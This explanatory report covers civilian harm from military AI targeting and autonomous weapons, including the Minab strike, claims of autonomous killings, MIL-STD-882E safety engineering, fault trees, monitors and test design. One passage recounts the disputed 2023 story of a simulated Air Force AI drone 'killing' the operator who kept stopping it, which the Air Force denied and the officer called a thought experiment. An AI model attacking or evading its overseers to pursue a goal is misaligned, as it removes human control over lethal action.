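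On 17 September, in the latest finding by an official body, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or a blast from the neighbouring base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which readers could easily take to mean that the planners knew it was a school. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, which carries a Reuters report, the mission held that the planners were aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly, which is a lower standard than knowledge.

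The mission also said that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. If so, the planners had unreliable recent information as well as an old database entry. The US State Department rejected the report as not credible.

The US has published nothing from its inquiry. By early March a preliminary review had found that the US was probably responsible, and KEYT reports that CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon's view of the cause was still not public, according to 72news.ru's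 *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian item that relays The Atlantic.

Of the five causes, stale data fits Minab best. The evidence is strong, since the satellite pictures agree with what officials told several news organisations. The evidence that trust in Maven contributed is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government can read. They did not say how many staff trusted the program or whether those people handled the Minab file.

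### Libya, 2020, and other claims of a first autonomous killing

The Libyan case has long been cited as the supposed first killing by an autonomous weapon. Its source is a March 2021 report by the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya, about fighting the year before. The panel wrote that as commander Khalifa Haftar's forces retreated, they and their supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

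The passage does not identify a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose and killed someone. The word "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted drones may have made the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator at a distance. The remark about programming describes a capability, but an operator can also control a weapon that has an autonomous mode. The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it needed to establish that the drone had reached Libya but did not need to establish who or what had selected its targets. STM, the manufacturer, has said that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the command.

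Haftar's retreating soldiers were also combatants, so even a proven autonomous attack on them would not be evidence of harm to bystanders unless civilians were driving in the convoys. The case therefore cannot be assigned to any of the five causes.

A more recent claim has a similar weakness. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that ten of its quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The manufacturer said the drones had been instructed to destroy everything they encountered and had killed two Russian soldiers. The journal adds "if true". The manufacturer was in a position to know, but it also benefits from the claim that its drones work.

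### The US Navy's runaway boat

Hehir's example of the capsized tug is better evidence of a loss of control, but it has little to do with targeting. An August 2025 Reuters report describes what appears to be the same accident. During a Navy test, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel made by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person familiar with the matter attributed both this accident and a collision between two uncrewed boats a few weeks later to a combination of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

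The captain was a bystander in the sense that includes a weapon's own crew in training, and the first of the five causes, a software fault, fits best. A single anonymous source is weak support for the details, though the capsizing itself is not in much doubt. The vessel did not select the support boat as a target or fire at it, but the accident shows that a human supervisor provides little protection when a machine close to people stops responding. Hehir's figure is three minutes without control, and a moving vessel can injure someone beside it in far less time.

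### Why it is hard to blame software, or to clear it

A weapon that works usually destroys the best evidence of how it chose its target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could study intact hardware because some of the Russian drones failed to explode, and they could read the files on the computer because they were unencrypted. Future investigators may not have either advantage. According to Hindustan Times, enforcing a treaty that allowed drones whose targets are chosen by an operator, but banned drones that choose their own, would depend on this sort of wreckage.

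Software that only recommends targets leaves no physical evidence at the scene of a strike. Fragments at Minab could identify a Tomahawk, but only the military's own records could show what Maven had displayed to the people who approved the strike. In March, even the military's investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached CENTCOM, according to The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The dispute over Israel's Lavender and Gospel has lasted so long partly because outsiders cannot see Israel's records either.

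No treaty obliges a military to disclose whether software contributed to a strike. A defence bill in the US House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a House committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completion, The Straits Times reports. But the Pentagon largely controls when an investigation counts as complete. In October a Pentagon official still described the Minab investigation as "ongoing", although people involved had told Bloomberg in September that the report was nearly complete.

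Most of those who do speak have a reason to prefer one answer. Ukraine gains support if other countries believe Russia is releasing uncontrolled machines over Ukrainian cities. If software killed the children in Minab, opponents of military AI would gain a powerful example and Palantir could lose a contract. The US military has reasons to prefer either answer, since blaming Maven would take some pressure off its officers but would also discredit a program that it now uses for much of its planning. Politicians have interests too. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes a critic who fears, because of President Trump's attempts to deflect blame, that political pressure could alter the inquiry's findings.

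People with a stake in the answer may still be telling the truth, but their admissions deserve more weight than their denials or accusations. This is one reason to believe the American officials who said that their own side hit the school. Palantir's denial and Ukraine's reading of the drone's files deserve less weight because neither is an admission, though independent experts could examine the files if Ukraine released them.

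Even complete records might not settle how much of the blame belongs to software. The usual test is whether the victims would have lived if the software had behaved differently. At Minab, a warning from Maven might have saved the school, but so might an updated database, a larger civilian-harm team, or an officer who looked at a recent photograph. Each of these omissions can be called a cause, so someone who wants to emphasise or excuse the software's role can choose which ones to cite.

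The lack of a proven recognition error is weak evidence that such errors are rare. If a drone mistook a family's van for a military truck and destroyed it, the explosion would probably also destroy the recognition software's output. The army that launched the drone might never learn of the mistake, or might keep it secret. The survivors could report only that a drone had hit their van.

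## How do engineers design against accidental fire?

A strike often destroys the evidence of what caused it, so engineers try to work out beforehand how a weapon might kill the wrong people. In the United States they use a method called system safety, for which the military has had a standard since 1969. The present edition is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. The department amended it in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended text as current.

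The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and a mishap as an unintentional event that causes harm. The method therefore deals with accidental fire and mistaken identity, but offers little protection against a commander who knows that civilians are present and attacks anyway.

### Following one hazard through the process

In an invented example, an automatic gun guards a military base beside a public road. Recognition software identifies attackers, and fire-control software aims and fires the gun. The hazard is that the gun fires while a civilian is in the line of fire.

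The standard's process has eight steps. The programme manager and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards and who may accept the risks that remain. They then list the hazards and their causes. The gun could hit a bystander because the recogniser labels a driver as an attacker or misses a cyclist behind a real attacker, because the gun's mount is out of line, because a short circuit fires the gun, or because an operator presses the wrong button. The engineers record all of this in a hazard log, which they maintain for the life of the weapon.

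Next they rate the severity and probability of the mishap. A mishap is "catastrophic", the top severity category, if it could kill anyone, whether one person or fifty, or if it could cost $10 million or more. An appendix to the standard gives example figures for probability. The two ratings together determine the level of risk.

| Probability level | Example figure | Risk level if the mishap could kill |
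|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen | None |

The "remote" band is very wide. A gun that would kill a civilian once in 2,000 engagements and one that would do so once in 900,000 both count as a serious risk. If the engineers estimate that the software would order the gun to fire with a civilian in the way once in 20 engagements, then without safeguards the mishap is "probable" and the risk is high.

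The fourth step is to look for ways to reduce the risk, which the standard ranks by effectiveness. The most effective is to remove the hazard, here by putting the gun where it cannot point at the road. If that isn't possible, the engineers should change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe. Next come engineered safeguards such as inhibits, then warning devices such as a siren, and finally signs, procedures and training. The standard advises against relying on this last group alone when a mishap could kill.

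A supervisor who watches a screen and presses a stop button depends on warnings, procedures and training, which are the weakest measures in this ranking. Yet an example table in another appendix treats a human action as equal to an independent interlock. The ranking seems more accurate, because cadets in the West Point experiment followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, which would be a very high failure rate for an inhibit.

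The engineers then put the chosen measures in place and check that they work. Before the weapon exposes anyone to the hazard, an official with the proper authority must formally accept the remaining risk. The last step is to keep reviewing the hazard for as long as the weapon is in service. The engineers should reassess it if, for example, the town opens a bus stop opposite the base or the army moves the gun. The Patriot batteries in Saudi Arabia needed this kind of review in 1991, because crews were running them for days when the designers had expected hours.

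### Grading software by its control over the hazard

Probability ratings suit hardware better than software. Engineers can measure how often a type of relay fails by running thousands of them, but a programming error is present in every copy of the program and causes harm only under certain conditions. The standard says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, so it has engineers combine the severity of the mishap with how much control the software has over it. The result sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing.

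| Software control category | Meaning | Work required if the mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing else can be counted on to step in and prevent the mishap | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards, or an operator responding at once to a display, have time to prevent it | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | A person or another system must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions; several independent safeguards exist | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
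| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information | None |

Here, "autonomous" means that nothing can intervene in time, whereas in weapons policy it depends on who chose the target.

If a programme leaves out work that the top grade requires, the manager must record the risk as high, then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. The standard does not itself keep the weapon out of service.

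Software that only recommends targets could plausibly qualify for category 3, because a person has to order the attack and other checks exist. Nobody would then have to analyse its code. The lower grade makes sense only if the other checks are independent of the software. If analysts approve suggestions in 20 seconds, or see only the information the software gives them, the software has more control than its grade implies.

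NATO practice overlaps with the American method. MIL-STD-882E refers users to both a NATO guide on munitions software, AOP-52, and the American *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* for advice on carrying out the analyses. In British practice, the safety case is more central. It is a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Layers between an error and a shot

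The most direct safeguard is an inhibit. Two inhibits are independent if no single fault can disable both, which usually requires separate sensors, power supplies, wiring and code. The standard's example table rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent it from causing a death. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

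Forbidden sectors stop a gun from firing in certain directions, such as towards the road. Software can enforce the boundary, and a metal stop can physically block the gun from turning past it. At Lohatla neither protected the crews, because the software boundaries did not work in manual mode and the metal stops were apparently missing.

Engineers can also give a guided munition a permitted area and a deadline, in line with the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons. The deadline matters because information about a target goes out of date, as in the Red Cross's example of the bus that had carried soldiers.

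An abort function lets the crew call off an attack after launch. Under the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, officials were to include three features in safety reviews of future weapons: making a munition harmless, aborting it after launch by a pre-planned method, and adjusting the size of its explosion. The plan led to the 2023 amendment of MIL-STD-882E. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment defined civilian harm and added civilian-harm requirements to a list of examples that programmes should look for. Her summary includes no rule that a weapon must have any of the three features.

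Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its data, for example because a camera fails or a radio link drops. The safe state for the gun beside the road is to stop firing. A missile in flight has no completely safe state, because it has to come down somewhere. On a ship under missile attack, the crew may die if a gun stops firing. When designers choose a safe state, they therefore decide in advance who will be in danger if something breaks.

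None of these layers protects bystanders from an attack the user intends. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the petrol station was inside the area where the drone's operators wanted it to attack.

### When two safeguards fail together

Engineers often calculate the combined effect of several safeguards with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mishap back to its causes. If any one of several causes would be enough to produce the mishap, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as these are small. If the causes must all occur together, they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent.

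Suppose the gun has two inhibits. One blocks firing when a heat sensor detects a person near the line of fire, and the other does the same with radar. Each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The gun shoots at a civilian only if the software wrongly orders it to fire and both inhibits fail. If their failures are independent, both inhibits fail together once in every million times they are needed.

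Now suppose that 5 per cent of each inhibit's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. The joint rate becomes

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000, some 50 times worse. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. Adding a third inhibit with the same weakness would leave the rate at about 5 in 100,000, although a calculation that assumed independence would promise one in a billion. Giving each inhibit its own power supply would do much more good.

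The shared cause also changes the hazard's official rating. In the table, the software still wrongly orders fire in one engagement in 20, and the gun is used in 500 engagements during its life.

| Safeguards | Chance per engagement | Risk level | Chance over the gun's life | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20 | High | Almost certain | High |
| Two independent inhibits | 1 in 20 million | Medium | 1 in 40,000 | Serious |
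| Two inhibits, 5% shared failures | About 1 in 390,000 | Serious | About 1 in 790 | High |

The same gun can therefore rate as a medium or a high risk, depending on whether the engineers noticed the shared cause and whether they counted per engagement or per lifetime. The standard allows either method as long as the programme documents its definitions.

Shared causes are a particular problem when both safeguards use machine learning. If the designers replaced the radar with a second recogniser that checked the same camera picture for people, mud on the lens would blind both checks. Separate cameras would solve that, but two recognisers trained on the same pictures would still tend to make the same mistakes. If those pictures included few people lying on the ground, both might miss a wounded man. The shared portion of failures could then be far more than 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, two checks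 that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together about once in 2,000, so the second check would only halve the failures.

Learned checks may also fail much more often than once in 1,000 demands. The detector that Onyenweaku and colleagues tested missed 27 per cent of largely hidden pedestrians. If two detectors each missed that many and their errors were independent, they would both miss the same pedestrian about 7 per cent of the time. If half of each detector's misses had a shared cause, the figure would be about 15 per cent.

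### What machine learning disturbs

The standard requires engineers to analyse the code of software with the most control over a lethal hazard. This works for a conventional program because its mistakes are in the code, where a careful reader may find them. A recogniser's code mostly describes routine arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from its training. An engineer could read every line, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the recogniser will mistake a farmer's lorry for a military truck.

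The requirements are also difficult to analyse. An engineer can specify exactly where a gun may point, but nobody can fully specify who counts as a civilian, because that depends on conduct and circumstances that a camera may not show. In practice, the labelled training pictures serve as the specification. If none of them shows a person sheltering behind a wall with a blanket over their head, the developers have not specified how the recogniser should classify such a person.

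*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) points out that MIL-STD-882E gives no guidance on machine learning. Green was giving his own views, but he quoted the cover letter to a draft revision, prepared by Air Force Materiel Command in January 2021, which called the standard "woefully lacking" on the subject. The draft was to include a criticality index for AI, like the existing one for software, but the index was unfinished. An Army presentation, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), also criticized the lack of detailed guidance.

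Progress since then has been slow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the responsible council approved. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to 882E.

Parts of the older method still work well. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, analysed AI aids for air and missile defence. It includes a failure tree for a ship defending itself, which starts with an attack on people or vehicles that are not hostile and traces it back to the training data. Engineers can therefore still list the hazard and its likely causes, but it is harder for them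 to show that they have removed a cause when it is a gap in a large set of training images.

One response is to set a numerical limit on how often the learned component may fail. Both MIL-STD-882E and aviation guidelines avoid assigning failure probabilities to ordinary software and rely on careful development instead. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both careful development and a failure probability for learned components, and gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pai uses a fault tree for the whole system to derive the learned component's limit, which is no more than two failures from missed signs in 10,000 flights.

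The detector gets 12 images in which to find each sign. If one detection were enough and misses were independent, a detector that missed the sign in half of all images would miss it in all 12 only once in 4,096 attempts, which is close to the target. But images taken moments apart look much alike, and a fixed model repeats its mistakes, so the true rate could be many times higher. The warning system's target is also lenient, because a failure counts as "minor" while the pilot is still looking out of the window. A weapon's recogniser would need a much stricter target unless other safeguards provided most of the protection.

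### Safety cases for learned components

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For the gun, the main claim might be that, on this road, it will fire with a civilian in the way less than once in a million engagements. The argument would divide that figure between the recogniser and the inhibits, and the evidence would be test results and design analyses. A critic could then challenge a specific step, for instance by asking whether anyone had tested the recogniser in fog.

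Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on predictable components and known ways of failing, and that AI systems have neither. They write mainly about generative models, such as chatbots. A recogniser that has stopped learning is more predictable, but its developers still find out what it can do only by testing it after training, and each retraining may change its behaviour. For example, Maven's suppliers retrained its algorithms overnight in 2022, and a safety case for the old versions would not have covered the new ones.

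Test evidence can also mislead when engineers combine results from different conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a system's operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy and night", recording successes and failures separately for each, and weighting each record by how often the situation is likely to occur. They tried this on a detector for driverless cars, using ordinary road pictures.

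| Situation | People in the pictures | People found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog and how little evidence supports it. With only 22 people in fog, the detector's true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent. Engineers who see the separate records can collect more foggy pictures or forbid using the system in fog.

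The method has limits. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, so ten conditions produce 1,024, many of them with no pictures. In the researchers' test set, a truck on a foggy night appeared once, and the detector missed it. Someone also has to sort the evidence correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under foggy dawn, the detector's score for foggy dawn rose. Engineers also cannot keep a record for a situation they haven't thought of.

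### Monitors, abstention and vetoes

Other safeguards work while the weapon is in use. A runtime monitor is a program that raises an alarm when the recogniser's output looks unreliable. Some monitors measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures, a method Beemelmanns and colleagues used to correct confidence scores.

But a monitor that flags unfamiliar images can miss wrong answers about familiar ones. If the recogniser mistakes a civilian lorry for an army lorry of the same model, the image contains nothing unfamiliar for the monitor to flag. Like the distance check in the study by Onyenweaku and colleagues, a monitor may also work only on objects that the recogniser has already found.

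A recogniser can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low or the monitor raises an alarm. In the earlier example of a crowded town, the recogniser reported 9 real targets and 100 false ones. If abstention removed 80 per cent of the false reports and 10 per cent of the real ones, about 8 real and 20 false would remain. Precision would rise from 8 to 29 per cent, but most reports would still be wrong. Abstaining when confidence is low helps much less if the confidence scores are inflated, as they were in the US Air Force's experimental targeting AI.

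Designers must also choose how the program responds when the recogniser abstains. The program should treat an uncertain result as no target when looking for targets, and as a possible person when checking for bystanders. If it treated uncertainty in the bystander check as "nobody found", it would allow the gun to fire because the recogniser was unsure.

The alternative is to refer doubtful cases to a person. Green lists this among the controls that keep an AI system safe when it fails. The system detects its own uncertainty and alerts an operator, who can override it. This works if referrals are rare, but in a crowded town they could be frequent, and the operator would then be short of time and independent information, like any other supervisor.

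A simpler safeguard is a piece of conventional code that can veto the recogniser. It might block any shot outside the permitted sector or after the deadline, whatever the recogniser's confidence score. Engineers can read all of this code and test its boundaries, and it does not depend on the recogniser's training data. Under MIL-STD-882E, an item that guards against a lethal hazard is itself safety-critical, so the veto needs close examination too, but that is practical for a short program. Engineers must still examine the recogniser, because the standard requires the same work for "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" software when a mishap could kill.

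Conventional code can still fail, as the Patriot's range gate did at Dhahran because of a small clock error. A veto also depends on its inputs. If the navigation system reports the wrong position, the program may approve a shot that lands outside the permitted area. At Minab, a program that compared targets with a list of protected buildings would have stopped the strike only if someone had put the school on the list.

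A veto's main limit is that it can test only what engineers can measure and write as a rule, such as position, time, speed or size. Over open sea, where ships have had time to leave, rules about position and speed may exclude nearly all civilians as targets. In a street where fighters and families walk together, no such rule separates them, so the weapon depends on the recogniser or a person to distinguish them.

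## How are these systems tested before use?

Engineers can check a short veto program by reading it, but they have to run a recogniser to learn how it behaves, so most of the evidence about a weapon that depends on a recogniser comes from tests. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, argues that AI does not change the basic steps of test design. Testers still identify the tasks a system will perform, choose measurable outcomes, and list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes. They then pick combinations of conditions to test so that the results support conclusions about the whole range.

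For bystanders, the most important choice in a test is which outcomes to count. In the invented example of a gun guarding a base beside a public road, testers who count only hits on attackers would give a perfect score to a gun that hits every attacker and also a passing cyclist. To measure the danger to the cyclist, they have to put a stand-in for a cyclist in the scene and count how often the gun would have hit it.

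The US military divides testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets the technical specifications in its contract. In operational testing, typical troops use it in conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers judge whether it can accomplish its mission. Aircraft traditionally had to pass developmental testing before operational testing began, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study of the US Air Force. The study committee found that this sequence does not work for AI, because developers keep retraining it after it enters service.

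### Seven stages of testing

A thorough programme would test the gun in seven stages. The table gives a typical measure for each stage and one fault that the stage would miss.

| Stage | Typical measure | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Precision, and the share of people found | The tracker swaps two people's labels |
| Simulation | Share of engagements in which a shot endangers a civilian | Glare that the simulated camera does not reproduce |
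| Real hardware fed simulated signals | Delay between a signal and the response | A camera out of line with the barrel |
| Range trial with stand-ins for people | Times the gun would have fired with a stand-in in danger | Failure to recognise people who run or crouch |
| Live fire | Distance between the aim point and the impact | Recognition errors in a crowd |
| Trial by ordinary troops | Share of false targets that the crew approves | Errors in snow, if the trial takes place in summer |
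| Monitoring after fielding | Confirmed wrong identifications per 1,000 reports | A person whom neither the software nor the crew noticed |

Testing on held-out data, which are labelled pictures that the developers did not use in training, is the cheapest stage and can be very fast. The National Academies report that one developer working on Project Maven built an evaluation system that cut the time to assess a model from months to hours. But they also found that such tools check a model's accuracy in isolation and do not yet fully address what happens when engineers connect it to the rest of a system.

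The test pictures also have to be independent of the training pictures. If one frame of a video is used for training and the next for testing, the test picture is nearly identical to one the recogniser was trained on. Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. Each time developers adjust the recogniser to improve its score, they fit it a little more closely to those particular pictures, so a test set they have used fifty times is no longer really separate from the training process.

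Testers can run the whole system in a simulated scene, where a child can enter the line of fire ten thousand times without danger to anyone. The results are useful only if the simulation matches reality closely enough, so testers have to validate it by repeating some scenes with real equipment. If the recogniser detects 95 per cent of people in simulated dusk but 70 per cent in real dusk, the simulation overstates how well the recogniser works at dusk. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that programmes don't each build their own. This would save effort and make results easier to compare, though an error in a shared tool would affect every programme that used it.

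The third stage uses the weapon's own computer and wiring, and perhaps its motors, but replaces the sensor's output with artificial signals. It is good at exposing timing faults. A 100-hour run could have revealed the Patriot's clock error before the Dhahran attack, though in a one-hour run the error would have been small enough for testers to dismiss. The US Missile Defense Agency extensively uses real hardware joined to simulation, according to the National Academies.

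Testers can set up the complete gun, unloaded, on an outdoor range and record when it would have fired. Mannequins stand in for civilians, if necessary with heaters to imitate body warmth and carts to move them. A recogniser may find an upright mannequin in the open more easily than a real person, which would make the gun look safer than it is. Testers can check this by filming mannequins and volunteers in the same poses, with no weapon present, and comparing how often the recogniser finds each.

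Live fire adds recoil, vibration and heat, which can break parts or shake a sensor out of line. It might expose a weak pin like the one that failed at Lohatla. But safety rules keep people well away from real ammunition, so the scene in front of the gun is emptiest when the gun itself is most realistic. (In American usage, "live fire test and evaluation" has a narrower meaning. It covers how well weapons destroy their targets and how well vehicles and crews survive being hit.)

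Porter and colleagues acknowledge that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They suggest treating these systems like newly qualified doctors in a hospital. The military would first deploy only the least risky function, under supervision, while the software recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. For example, the roadside gun might spend a year only tracking and recording while soldiers controlled the trigger. Nearly everyone who passed would be a civilian, so the record would provide excellent data on false alarms. It would include few real attackers, so it would provide much less evidence of how well the gun protects the base.

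In trials, ordinary troops make mistakes that engineers would not, because the engineers already know how the system works. Troops may leave the system running for days, misread the display or approve whatever the software suggests. A realistic trial also has to surprise them. The Aegis tests were less realistic in this respect because crews could partly predict the threats.

A realistic test is also of little use if nobody measures the results. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, which relays New Scientist, gives more details of a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten drones attacked without supervision near Bakhmut, in what the manufacturer called a test. The drones sent back no video and nobody recorded the attacks, so the unit later sent piloted drones to look, which found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. The test could not have shown how often the drones chose the wrong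 target, because nobody had a complete list of what they had hit or ignored.

Monitoring extends testing into real use. Porter and colleagues recommend that systems record data about themselves and that militaries build a secure way to collect it. The National Academies point out that units near the front often lack the communications capacity to send back that much data. In October 2026, GAO, the congressional audit agency, reported on a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were still at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

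### Choosing the conditions

Testers cannot try every condition, so they have to infer how a system will behave in the ones they don't test. This is fairly safe for the mechanical parts of a gun. If its shots land close to the aim point at 100 metres and at 300, they will very probably do so at 200. Recognisers are less predictable. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) notes that many AI models fail in brittle, counterintuitive ways when sensor data are noisy or incomplete. For example, a recogniser might detect people at dusk or in rain but miss them when it rains at dusk.

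Suppose the testers of the roadside gun vary five conditions (light, weather, clutter, range and the number of people nearby), each with three levels. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing each one for an hour would take just over six 40-hour weeks.

One smaller test plan starts with an easy scene and changes one condition at a time. It has 11 set-ups, made up of the easy scene and two changes for each of the five conditions. But it never combines two difficulties, so it would not include a crowd at night.

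A designed experiment can do much better with the same number of set-ups, by covering every pair of levels. Five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 90 combinations to cover. Each set-up covers ten of them at once. Nine set-ups would therefore be enough if none overlapped, but with five conditions some overlap is unavoidable and the minimum is 11. This is one such plan:

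| Set-up | Light | Weather | Clutter | Range | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Low | Short | None |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Medium | Medium | Many |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Medium | Medium | Few |
| 4 | Dusk | Fog | Low | Medium | Few |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | High | Short | Few |
| 6 | Dusk | Rain | Medium | Long | None |
| 7 | Day | Fog | High | Long | Few |
| 8 | Dusk | Clear | High | Long | Many |
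| 9 | Night | Rain | Low | Long | Many |
| 10 | Night | Fog | Medium | Short | Many |
| 11 | Night | Fog | High | Medium | None |

Every pair of levels from two different conditions appears together in at least one set-up. For instance, set-up 7 combines fog with a long range. Changing one condition at a time would cover only 50 of the 90 pairs.

The plan can also help find a cause. Suppose the gun endangers people only in set-ups 9 and 10. Both take place at night with many people nearby, and they share no other level. The gun behaves safely at night in set-ups 3 and 11 and among many people in set-ups 2 and 8, so the testers should suspect the combination of night and crowds. They could then run more night scenes with crowds, changing one thing at a time, to confirm the cause.

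The 11 set-ups cover every pair of levels, but they can include at most 110 of the 270 combinations of three levels. This plan never combines night, high clutter and many people, as on a busy street after dark, and testers who expect trouble there should add that combination. They also need to repeat each set-up many times, since one safe pass is weak evidence. Finally, they need to weight the results by how often each situation occurs, because the plan has fog in four of its 11 set-ups, while the road may be foggy on only ten days a year.

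Real systems face many more than five conditions, and a test plan can include only those that someone has thought of. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recalls that six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in February 2007. Some of the code apparently could not handle the sudden change of date. Tests that varied weather, altitude and speed would not have revealed this fault unless someone had also thought to include crossing the date line.

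### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can also look directly for scenes in which a weapon fails. A search program might start with a simulated scene in which the gun's shot passes four metres from a cyclist. It changes the scene slightly, keeps any change that brings the shot closer, and repeats. After a few hundred changes, it may reach a scene in which the shot hits the cyclist, perhaps with a low sun and a van hiding half of the bicycle. Engineers can then add similar pictures to the training data or forbid firing in those conditions.

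Such a search finds examples of failures but doesn't give a failure rate, because the program looks for failures instead of sampling normal road conditions. Finding 30 failures in a day could mean that the gun is dangerous or that the search is good. The search also tends to find failures caused by flaws in the simulation, such as an unrealistic shadow, so testers should reproduce each important failure with real equipment before drawing conclusions from it.

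An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the National Academies that one of its main aims for AI was to prevent "intolerable outcomes", which each programme would have to define for itself. The office was studying how to test systems at the edges of their operating conditions. It also planned to have specialist teams play the enemy and attack the AI, as they already did in computer security tests. These tests help protect bystanders only if a programme counts harm to them as an intolerable outcome.

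Developers may not welcome test results. In June 2023, newspapers reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator, who kept stopping it from attacking. The Air Force replied that it had never run such a simulation, and the officer who told the story said he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood argues that if the simulation had taken place, it would have done what tests are meant to do, and that calls to abandon a project after every failure encourage developers to hide failures.

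This is a reasonable warning, but a firm that hopes to sell a weapon has a reason to avoid difficult tests even without the threat of public outcry. Wood's argument for tolerating failures in development is therefore strongest when someone outside the project can see the results and stop the weapon from entering service.

### Testing again after each update

When developers retrain a recogniser, they change many of the numbers that determine its answers, so it can start making mistakes on cases it used to get right. Testers therefore repeat the old tests on the new version, a practice engineers call regression testing.

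A software update can raise a recogniser's average score while making it worse at finding some groups of people. In an invented example, the old version finds 900 of 1,000 partly hidden people and the new version finds 930. The new version finds 70 people the old one missed, but misses 40 the old one found. If most of those 40 were lying on the ground, the update has made the weapon more dangerous to the wounded. Testers can detect this only if they compare the two versions picture by picture or keep separate scores for each group.

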